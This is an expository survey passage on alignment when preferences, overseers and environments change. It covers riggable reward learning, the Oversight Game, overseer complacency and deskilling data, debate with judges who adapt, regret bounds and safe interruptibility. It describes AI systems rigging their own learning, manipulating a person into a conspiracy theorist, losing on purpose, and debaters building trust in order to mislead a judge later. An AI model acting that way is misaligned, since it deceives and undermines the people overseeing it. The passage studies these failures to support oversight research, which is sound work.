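An AI can also manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI will play chess as white or black, and the AI gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. With or without this swap, the AI is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win as for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

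A riggable process can even lead the AI to choose an action that is worse by every reward function. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers its reward by 1 whatever its career. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Asking the father would have been better by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, since neither depends on the parent's answer. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy accept a certain loss by all of them.

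The paper also tests a small grid world in which a robot could ask a parent or go straight to the money or to a stethoscope. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot learned not to ask. If it didn't ask, the learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so going for the money appeared to be worth 4.9, although it was worth −0.1 under the correct reward function.

These results don't require a stationary kernel, because the next observation may depend on the whole history. They do require the AI to know the relevant probabilities and someone to specify the learning process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Whether a process is riggable also depends on what the AI knows. If the child with independent parents could overhear them before asking, it would sometimes learn that they disagree and could then choose the answer it preferred.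 A process may therefore become riggable as the AI gets better at predicting people.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The AI maximises the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the AI on, instead of the reward they will actually write an hour from now. The AI can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written. Natural-shifts reward uses the same idea, and under both methods the AI can't learn from changes of mind that happen only because of its help. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This makes it hard to let people revise an AI's goal as they change their minds without giving the AI some power over the revision.

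With uninfluenceable learning, the AI's actions can't change the goal it learns, but they can still harm the person. Final reward is riggable, because the AI can choose which preferences Bob ends up with. Initial reward is uninfluenceable if the AI can only discover the person's starting preferences. But an AI that maximised initial reward encouraged the man to become an unhappy poet.

### Which changes of preference are legitimate?

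To choose among these objectives, a designer needs some view of which changes in a person should count. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by her own later judgment. This test allows the AI to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge can make the person approve of it, and suggests that she should agree both before and after the nudge that it benefits her. This protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, and would rule out teaching a pupil who resents the lessons at first. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to many steps and to every set of preferences that the person could reach.

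One could defend real-time scoring by arguing that if Bob really would gain 100 a step as a conspiracy theorist, the AI ought to make him one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that a person's welfare is a sum over time and that the scores he gives under different preferences are comparable. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Bob could also use the scores for strategic voting. If he knew how the AI would use them, he could change his −100 to −1,000 to block the influence. As a conspiracy theorist, he could raise his 100 in reply, and this escalation could continue indefinitely.

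Pettigrew has also proposed that people facing such choices should maximise a weighted average of what their different selves value. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step, but worry that someone who reconsidered the weights at each decision might keep abandoning her own plans. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the values. For example, Bob's score of −100 may already include how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that nobody can choose rationally when a decision changes the standards for judging it. But people often manage to help friends who are changing, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems can make similarly acceptable tradeoffs without a complete theory.

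They also suggest letting a person evaluate the change itself, so that Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist separately from objecting to what the AI shows him. But an AI might be able to change these second-order preferences too. The economist David George argues that they can still serve as a standard as long as they don't change along with ordinary preferences.

Some recent proposals consider why a person's judgements changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow changes in a person's moral judgements that come from better-formed preferences, but may have reason to ignore those that arise because she no longer considers all the information in front of her. It suggests reweighting the data for legitimate changes and using noise-tolerant training methods for random variation. Both require knowing why her answers changed, which may not be clear from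 the answers alone. If an AI persuaded her, her new judgements might look as stable and considered as any others.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if alignment means satisfying the preferences people express, an AI system that succeeds by shaping what people want can count as aligned just as much as one that respects their agency. The paper recommends adapting models from economics, political science and decision theory that represent preferences as layered and changing. Such models could include the facts that distinguish Bob from Diana, but someone would still have to decide which facts make a change in preferences legitimate.

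*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations, whose values change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden environmental changes. It studies how the strength of an AI's alignment interacts with these changes, the structure of social networks and the differences between people. In a population, it is harder to say what someone would have wanted without the AI, because even people who don't use it may be influenced by friends who do.

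## Oversight guarantees and overseers who adapt

People who supervise an AI also change. They learn when they can rely on it, tire of approving its requests, and may lose the skill to check its work. In the off-switch game, the human always answers when the AI defers. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, lets the human decide at every step whether to supervise.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

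The game starts with an agent that has a fixed policy, σ. At each step, σ proposes an action. A control layer, called the AI, then chooses either to "play", which carries out the proposal, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, an oversight procedure takes over and can keep the proposal, replace it, or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposal goes ahead.

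The human cannot override an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is infeasible or too expensive, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. The human and the AI move simultaneously because a person can't watch every decision as it happens.

The policy σ, the rules of the environment and the oversight procedure together determine the transition kernel, which is stationary. A human who gets worse at correcting the AI therefore changes the kernel, even if she oversees as often as before.

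### The local alignment theorem

In general, a change that helps one player in a game may hurt another. In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ, called the potential, tracks every player's incentives. If one player changes policy while the others keep theirs, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

V^i(π_i′, π_−i) − V^i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i)

Here i is the player who changes policy, and π_−i is the other players' policies. The equation must hold from every starting state. The simplest example is a team game, in which all players receive the same reward and Φ is their shared value.

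The definition lets us split each player's value into the potential and a remainder that the player's own policy cannot affect:

V^AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U^AI(π_H)

V^H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U^H(π_AI)

The theorem also relies on the ask-burden assumption that U^H does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. This excludes a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

Suppose the AI makes such a switch in one state and its value does not fall. The human's policy is unchanged, so U^AI is unchanged too, and Φ cannot have fallen. By the ask-burden assumption, U^H does not fall either. The human's value changes by the sum of the changes in Φ and U^H, so the human is no worse off. For example, if the AI gains 2 and sparing the human a question raises U^H by 0.5, the human gains 2.5.

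U^AI cancels only because the human's policy is fixed. If the human's policy changed at the same time as the AI's, U^AI might rise by 3 while Φ fell by 2. The AI would gain 1, and the human would lose 2 unless U^H rose enough to offset the loss.

Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a sequence of switches from asking to playing. If no switch leaves the AI worse off, the human's value never falls. But they again hold the human's policy fixed throughout.

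### What happens when the human responds

Suppose the AI has switched to playing and the human then adjusts her own policy. If the game is fixed and her adjustment raises her value, it raises Φ by the same amount, because U^H depends only on the AI's policy. She therefore keeps her earlier gain and adds the new one. The AI can then switch to playing in another state, and the theorem applies again with her new policy. Her value never falls, however long they alternate in this way, although the paper proves this only for the AI's switches.

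The AI's value may fall when the human adjusts, since U^AI depends on what she does. The AI might then do better by going back to asking, and the theorem does not protect the human from that switch. For example, if asking raises Φ by 1 but lowers U^H by 3, the AI gains 1 while the human loses. This cannot happen in a team game, where the two always gain or lose together.

The argument also assumes that the human changes for the better. If habit makes her inattentive, her value falls, and Φ falls with it. The theorem still holds for her new policy, but it then guarantees only that an AI that gains by playing leaves things no worse than asking an inattentive person would.

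### How closely the rewards must match

A potential game requires more agreement between the players than it appears to. Besides the team game, Overman and Bayati propose a design in which the human can intervene only by shutting the system down, asking does not reduce the AI's payoff, and the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. In a single-step version, the action is worth A to the AI and H to the human, and shutdown is worth 0 to both.

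Suppose the players start at play and trust, and change one choice at a time. If the AI switches to asking, it gains nothing, because the human still trusts it. If the human then switches to overseeing, the action doesn't happen and she loses H. If the AI goes back to playing, it gains A. If the human goes back to trusting, her payoff doesn't change. These changes in payoff add up to A − H. In a potential game, each equals the change in Φ, so they must add up to 0 when the players return to their starting choices. The one-step game is therefore a potential game only if A and H are equal.

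The theorem's conclusion still holds without the potential if H is larger, because an action that is good for the AI is then good for the human too. But if A is 5 and the human's preferences change so that H becomes −8, the AI still gains by playing whenever the human might have shut it down, while she now loses, ignoring the small penalty for a question.

A further result tolerates some disagreement. Each player's reward may differ from a shared reward by up to κ at each step. If the AI then gains by switching from asking to playing, the human loses at most

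4κ / (1 − γ).

A mismatch of κ at every step adds up to at most κ / (1 − γ) over the whole future. The proof counts this bound four times, once for each player under each of the two AI policies, so the human could lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is a loss of 4, which is 400 times the mismatch at a single step.

The proof of this bound does not assume that the human's policy stays the same. It compares each player's value with the shared value, and this comparison holds for any pair of policies. So if both players change and the AI ends up no worse off than it began, the human still loses at most 4κ / (1 − γ). For an overseer who adapts, this is a better guarantee than the exact theorem, provided that κ is small and covers the largest mismatch of the whole run. If overseeing becomes more tiring, so that the human's actual reward for it falls by 0.1 while the shared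 reward stays as the designer wrote it, κ is 0.1 and the bound is 40.

### When the game itself changes

The potential is specific to one game, and it changes if the costs of asking and overseeing change, new hazards appear, or a developer replaces σ with a newer model. The theorem compares two policies within a single game, so it does not establish whether the human is better off after such a change.

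One of the paper's own scenarios shows why this matters. A user who is giving a party asks an AI to open a smart lock for everyone she invited by email, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations. If the AI goes ahead without checking, it lets in the wrong people with probability 0.8, at a penalty of 40, so the expected penalty is 32. Asking and overseeing each have a cost of 3. Leaving aside what happens later in the task, both players receive these payoffs at this step:

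| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| AI asks | −35 | −6 |

The best outcome is for the AI to ask and the human to oversee. But the AI playing and the human trusting is also a Nash equilibrium, because either player who changes alone gets −35 instead of −32. The AI gains by asking only if the human oversees with probability above 3/32, or about 9.4 per cent, and the human gains by overseeing only if the AI asks more often than that.

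Suppose this step used to be harmless, for example because the inbox held only one invitation. The two players will have learned to play and trust there, which was right at the time. When the step becomes dangerous, they are already at the bad equilibrium, and neither has a reason to switch alone. Random exploration may not be enough to move them away from it. If the human normally trusts but one time in ten picks at random between trusting and overseeing, she oversees 5 per cent of the time, and the AI still does better to play.

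A second theorem in the paper concerns team games with a penalty for unsafe actions. If any safe pair of policies exists, then among the safe pairs there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without making the pair unsafe. The theorem establishes that a good outcome exists, but not that learning will reach it. The convergence results for potential games guarantee only that players who improve their policies independently will end up near some Nash equilibrium, and playing and trusting can be such an equilibrium.

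Raising the penalty does not remove the bad equilibrium. Overman and Bayati prove that the best pair of policies overall is safe if the penalty is large enough and every unsafe pair has at least some fixed probability of a violation. The penalty may have to be larger than their formula gives, because the proof counts each violation at full weight although later ones are discounted. But even with a penalty of 4,000 instead of 40, a player who changes policy alone prevents no violations. The larger penalty does lower the threshold for asking to about 0.09 per cent, which makes it more likely that a little exploration will be enough.

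### Experiments with simulated overseers

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a small grid. They trained σ to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on those paths, so σ walked straight through it. Both players received the same reward, with penalties of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human could recognise dangerous steps and replaced them with random safe ones, but it had no information about the route to the goal.

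As the two players learned, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and interventions from about 50 to 28.2 per cent of steps. The AI learned to ask near lava, and the human learned to oversee there. The lava appeared once, before either of them started learning, and then stayed in place. The experiment therefore shows that an oversight layer can correct an agent whose world has changed, but not that the layer itself can handle further change.

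In a variant, only the AI received a penalty for asking (0.05) and only the human received one for overseeing (0.5). There were again no violations at the end, when the AI asked on about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw on about 32 per cent. The bound would have permitted a much worse result, since with κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 it allows a loss of 200, equal to four steps into the lava.

The main experiment used 144 tasks adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants work with tools such as email and payment services. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned together on 114 of the tasks, one acting as the AI and the other as the human. On the other 30 tasks, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, these rates were 3.9 and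 2.7 per cent.

Both models began with instructions to be careful about risky or ambiguous actions, and at risky steps they asked and oversaw about 85 per cent of the time from the start. That is far above the 9.4 per cent threshold in the smart-lock example, so the learners started well away from the bad equilibrium. The simulated human was also easy to rely on. Whenever the AI asked and she oversaw, the next step was safe, and the penalty for overseeing stayed at 3 however often she did it. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

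### How real overseers change

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, during about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

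The oversight game has no move for this strategy, because its human cannot stop an AI that plays. A model of these users would need to give the human a third option, watching and interrupting, and the theorem would need a new proof.

The data do not establish that experience causes people to approve more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, suggests that trust builds gradually. It adds that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have just found a setting they already wanted. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked the agent will have given up earlier.

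Later figures from Anthropic suggest that attention declines as well. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and that review can become habitual. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because an attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max* describes a more informative test, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. In it, 1,053 people caught only 13.6 per cent of deliberately dangerous commands, and they caught fewer as a session went on. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with automatic checks. People in a test may also take less care than they would with their own files.

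Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an overseer in the smart-lock scenario prevents harm 13.6 per cent of the time when the AI asks. That is still above the 9.4 per cent threshold, so asking is worthwhile. But some of the paper's risky steps have an expected penalty of only 12.6, which raises the threshold to 24 per cent, and the AI would do better to stop asking at those steps. Once it stops, the human gains nothing by paying attention. The AI's switch doesn't violate the theorem, because it leaves both players better off than if the AI kept asking someone who seldom notices the danger.

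An overseer can also lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

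The doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so, as the review points out, the season, a different mix of patients or a trend already under way could explain some or all of the decline. The review found no other direct evidence on whether using AI makes doctors perform worse when they work without it.

A Norwegian trial has since looked for the effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI system, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

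| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, even after adjustment for differences between patients, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14), so the trial could have missed a modest change. They had also been practising for longer by then, and what they learned from that practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

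The Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI has gone. Their experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.69 times as high after exposure in Poland (interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times as high in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). These intervals overlap, so a small loss of skill would be compatible with both. The comparison is rough because the Polish figure is adjusted for other factors that affect detection, while the Norwegian one is not adjusted for differences between patients.

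If the human's skill at oversight depends on practice, the oversight game's kernel is no longer stationary, because what happens when she oversees depends on how often she has done so before. This change is endogenous, since an AI that plays more gives her less practice. The ask-burden assumption may also fail, because a human who needs practice benefits from being asked.

Adding her skill to the state would make the kernel stationary again. In a team game, the AI would then have a reason to ask her occasionally about harmless steps to keep her in practice. With the smart-lock numbers, such a question reduces the pair's reward by 6 in total, so it is worth asking if it raises her chance of preventing a later expected harm of 32 by more than about 19 percentage points. But both players would have to know how skilled she was. The Polish study estimated a decline in skill from 1,443 examinations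 by 19 doctors, and its confidence interval was still nearly nine percentage points wide.

### The judge in a debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which made the better case. If the debaters dispute the sum of a thousand numbers, for example, they can keep narrowing their disagreement to half of the remaining list. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

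According to Overman and Bayati's summary, Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, and it probably includes many that no judge could solve alone in reasonable time. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a version in which the honest side also needs only polynomial time, and in 2025 they gave conditions under which debates that break a problem into parts remain sound.

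All three results treat the judge as a fixed procedure. They define optimal play by working backwards from the judge's verdict on each possible transcript, finding the best last statement, then the best reply before it, and so on to the opening. The judge may learn during a debate, because her verdict is still a fixed function of the transcript. But if she also learns from one debate to the next, the same transcript can lead to different verdicts at different times, and none of these theorems covers that.

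One could apply the first theorem separately to each day's judge, as long as she still decides the last small point correctly. If she becomes careless, whether honesty remains the better strategy depends on what she does when she doesn't check. Suppose she checks the disputed number with probability c and otherwise tosses a coin. The honest debater then wins with probability (1 + c)/2, which is above one half for any positive c, so honesty is still better even if she checks only 13.6 per cent of the time. If she instead sides with whoever sounds more confident, and the dishonest debater has learned to sound that way, the honest debater wins only with probability c, so lying is the better strategy if she checks less than half the time.

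The judge can also fall behind without changing. Overman and Bayati cite a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. This worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability became too large.

A debater who repeatedly faces the same learning judge might also argue honestly about small matters to build her trust, or concede a debate it could have won, if this made her easier to mislead later. Neither side has a reason to lose a single debate on purpose, because one side's loss is the other's win. Over a series, both could gain from a judge who checks less, for instance if their developer rewards them for short debates as well as for winning.

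## Guarantees stated for a changing world

Proving that a learner converges is of little use when the optimal policy keeps changing. Guarantees for changing environments therefore usually bound how much reward the learner loses over time, regardless of the policy it ends up with.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Dynamic regret compares a learner with an agent that plays the best policy for each moment. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define it over T steps as

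Σ_t ( ρ*_t − E[r_t(s_t, a_t)] ).

Here r_t(s_t, a_t), which lies between 0 and 1, is the learner's average reward for the action it takes at step t. The benchmark ρ*_t is the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the kernel and reward stayed forever as they are at step t.

Two variation budgets measure how much the world changes:

B_r = Σ_t max_{s,a} | r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a) |

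B_p = Σ_t max_{s,a} Σ_s′ | p_{t+1}(s′ | s, a) − p_t(s′ | s, a) |

If the reward for one action falls from 1 to 0, this uses one unit of B_r, whether the fall takes one step or a thousand. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Cheung and colleagues' algorithm has a dynamic regret of at most

D (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

with high probability. S is the number of states and A is the average number of actions per state. D is the largest diameter the world ever has, where the diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to get between, by the quickest route.

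The algorithm estimates the kernel and reward from only the most recent steps, and this window should be shorter when the budget is larger. With two states, two actions and a million steps, the paper's formula gives a window of about 670 steps for a total budget of 100, and 67 steps for a budget of 10,000.

Even recent data can mislead a learner about where its actions lead. Suppose two rooms are joined by two doors, one open and one locked, so a robot can always cross in one step. If the open door sometimes changes and the robot keeps trying the locked one, its records may show 100 failures for every success. It will then conclude that the other room is almost unreachable. Cheung and colleagues prove that this can happen however long the window of recent data is, and they correct for it by making the algorithm plan more optimistically than its data support.

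Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, address a different problem. A learner that has settled on a good policy rarely tries the others, so it doesn't notice when one of them becomes better. Their method starts fresh copies of the learner at random times, some for short periods and some for long ones. If a fresh copy earns more than the earlier estimates allowed, the world must have changed, and the whole algorithm starts again. When D is known, its dynamic regret is at most the smaller of

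D S √(A L T) and D S^(2/3) A^(1/3) Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + D S √(A T),

again without constants and logarithms. Δ is B_r + B_p, and L is one more than the number of times that anything changes. The algorithm does not need to know either.

### When the budget is too large

Take the robot that carries a parcel to the other room for a reward of 1 or sweeps for 0.7. Its tenants sometimes stop wanting parcels, which makes crossing worth 0, and later want them again. Each change of mind uses one unit of the budget. There are two states and two actions, and D is 1. Over a million steps, with all hidden factors set to 1, the bounds on the average loss per step are:

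| Changes of mind | Cheung and colleagues | Wei and Luo, using Δ | Wei and Luo, using L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 200,000 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

No robot can lose more than 1 per step, so the bounds in the last row rule nothing out. The bounds stop being useful well before that row. A robot that always sweeps loses 0.3 per step while the tenants want parcels and nothing while they don't, which averages 0.15 if they want parcels half the time. With 10,000 changes, none of the bounds shows that learning is better than always sweeping.

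Larger worlds need much longer runs. With ten states, four actions and a diameter of 10, the first bound exceeds 1 per step for about the first 74 million steps, even if the world never changes.

A longer run helps only if the budget grows more slowly than T. If the tenants change their minds every 20 days on average, the budget grows in proportion to T, and the first bound stays at about 1.06 per day however long the run. According to Wei and Luo, no algorithm can have a better dependence on T, L and Δ than their bounds do, so under steady drift no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to 0.

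The bounds also require exogenous change. In the model of Cheung and colleagues, the kernel and reward vary independently of the learner's policy, and every state can be reached from every other under each moment's kernel. If the learner causes the change, the benchmark depends on the learner's past actions. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If r_t represents Bob's current preferences, dynamic regret is a form of real-time scoring, and once he has changed, the AI incurs no further regret as long as it keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

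### Opponents who adapt

When the environment changes because another party is adapting, researchers often compare the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. This is an easier standard than dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode. The best policy for each episode does at least as well as any fixed one, so a learner that can't match the best fixed policy can't have low dynamic regret either.

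The negative results concern Markov games, in which two players choose actions at each of H steps in each of K episodes. Some are computational, meaning the learner may have enough data but no feasible way to process it. Others are statistical, meaning the data contain too little information even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) prove in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* that if an opponent's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, finding a nearly best response to it is computationally as hard as learning parity with noise. In that problem, one sees random strings of bits, is told, not always correctly, whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, and has to find the positions. Cryptographers have based codes on its difficulty. This hardness can arise in a game with only two states and two actions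 per player, against an opponent that does not learn. It also arises when the opponent has no memory within an episode but changes its policy between episodes, even if it ignores what the learner does.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a statistical lower bound on regret for a learner that sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. The game works like a combination lock. The learner must get H binary choices right to earn a high reward, and the opponent scrambles the states at random so that they give no clue about which choices were right. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations. Regret over K episodes is at least on the order of min(√(2^H K), K), so the learner keeps losing at a steady rate until K is comparable to 2^H.

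Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove that even when the learner sees the opponent's actions, regret can still be of the order of min(K, 2^H) against a single fixed policy with memory. It can be nearly as large against an opponent who picks one of H memoryless policies at random for each episode, because the choice acts as a hidden state.

The statistical obstacle can disappear if the opponent reveals her whole policy after each episode. The regret then grows only as √K if the learner competes only with memoryless policies, or if the opponent uses few different policies. In the second case, the average regret goes to 0 if the number of policies she has used grows more slowly than √K. But Liu and colleagues prove that the computational obstacle remains, even if the learner knows the rules of the game and the small set of policies the opponent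 chooses from. An artificial agent could reveal its policy by publishing its program, but a person can't write down what she would do in every possible situation.

Changing goals are easier to handle than changing behaviour. Liu and colleagues note that several algorithms achieve sublinear regret against the best memoryless policy when an adversary can alter the rewards but not the transition kernel. Sublinear regret means that the average regret goes to 0.

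Tian and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, the minimax value, which is what the learner could secure against an opponent doing her worst. Their algorithm's regret against this benchmark grows only as K^(2/3). The minimax value is a sensible aim against a rival but a very low standard for an assistant, since a person who tried to could often make its help worthless. The opponents in the hardness proofs are also unlike most people an assistant would meet, because they are designed to hide information, whereas someone who wants help has a reason to reveal it.

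### Asking a mentor

An agent can have low average regret despite a few disasters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a stricter standard. In each round, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes it. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

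The agent can learn from the mentor only if her action for one input is informative about similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that when the agent copies her action from a nearby input, the risk rises by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even then, an agent that asks at a rate tending to 0 can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe when the mentor would have been perfectly safe. For example, suppose the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action, and L is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. A wrong guess adds an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

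Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where no mistake is fatal. For some of these classes, the inputs must also be partly random. The agent mostly follows whichever policies have best matched the mentor's answers so far. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the input is far from every stored example in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the agent's regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the input, and the share of rounds in which it asks is at most T^(−1/(4n+2)).

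Both approach 0 slowly. Over a million rounds, the formula for the share of rounds gives 10 per cent with one dimension and 72 per cent with ten. With ten dimensions, the formula gives 10 per cent only after 10^42 rounds.

This theorem allows the inputs to depend on everything that has happened, and the risks to vary from round to round in response to the agent. But the mentor's policy must stay fixed, which limits how much the risks can vary, because her old answers have to remain nearly as safe as her new ones would be.

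A simple calculation shows what could happen if the mentor changed her policy. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the agent asks her at random in 10 per cent of rounds. Suppose that halfway through, the right action changes for one input in ten, and the mentor changes her policy to match. The agent has stored examples near those inputs, so they don't look unfamiliar. It also ranks policies by their total errors, so it keeps following the old policy until that policy has accumulated as many errors as the new one did in the first half. That takes almost the whole second half, during which the agent makes about 45,000 mistakes. If each mistake has a one in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, the agent has about a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

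Adding the date to the input would make old answers more distant as time passes, so the agent would know when to ask again. But the limit on the number of questions grows with the range of the inputs, and if the date advances steadily, the limit soon exceeds the number of rounds. This is expected, since an agent that relies on a mentor's answers has to keep asking if those answers keep going out of date.

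In this model, an action can have no lasting effect except a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues posed as an open problem whether an agent could also learn to earn high reward in a decision process with irreversible actions and only one attempt, while its regret and number of questions both grew more slowly than T.

An agent can also learn by imitation. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) presents what it calls the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that does not reset. It also claims the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments, where earlier results covered only behaviour in the limit. Imitation requires the demonstrator to be stable, rather than the world. If she already has a settled way of driving in snow, the first snowfall doesn't change what the imitator has to learn. But the imitator's old examples become wrong if she changes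 how she drives on dry roads, even though the world is the same.

### Why tracking conflicts with full compliance

An agent can track a mentor who keeps changing only if it keeps asking at some minimum rate, and it can track a changing world only if it keeps exploring at some minimum rate. But the definition of safe interruptibility doesn't allow such exploration in places where people always interrupt the agent. None of the works above studies interruption, but the conflict follows from a short argument.

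If an interruption is always due in some state and the interruption policy is to sweep, the robot chooses its own action there with probability 1 − θ, where θ is the probability that it complies. It can't cross the corridor more often than that, however much it explores. A robot that complies 99.9 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 1,000 visits, on average, to cross once. The definition requires θ to approach 1, so the average wait grows without limit. With Orseau and Armstrong's square-root schedule and the constant set to 1, the average wait is at least 1,000 visits by the millionth visit and 10,000 by the hundred-millionth.

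Now suppose a coin toss every 1,000 visits decides whether the corridor is open or blocked for the next 1,000. Crossing is worth 1 when the corridor is open and 0 when it is blocked, sweeping is worth 0.7, and the robot considers only its immediate reward. The probability that it crosses even once between two tosses is at most 1,000 × (1 − θ), which goes to 0 as θ approaches 1. In that limit, the robot almost never learns the result of the latest toss.

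If the interruptions stopped at that point, the robot would have to guess whether the corridor was open. Sweeping loses 0.3 whenever the corridor is open, or 0.15 on average, and crossing loses 0.7 whenever it is blocked, or 0.35 on average. The average gap between the robot's reward and that of the best action at each step therefore can't fall below 0.15 in the limit. If the definition uses dynamic regret's benchmark, the robot fails even the weak form of safe interruptibility.

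A robot that nobody interrupts can't reach a gap of 0 either, but it can get very close by crossing once after each toss to find out the result. This loses 0.35 on average per 1,000 visits, or 0.00035 per visit. Compliance makes the loss more than 400 times as large. An interrupted robot that looked further ahead would lose less, because it could test the corridor soon after the interruptions stopped.

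The conflict depends on the drift being steady. If the intervals between changes keep getting longer, θ can rise slowly enough for the robot to cross many times in each interval, but the designer then has to know how quickly the drift is slowing. Stopping short of full compliance also helps only partly. If θ stays at 0.99, the robot chooses its own action on only about 10,000 of a million visits, and 100 changes are then about as hard to track as 10,000 would be for an uninterrupted robot.

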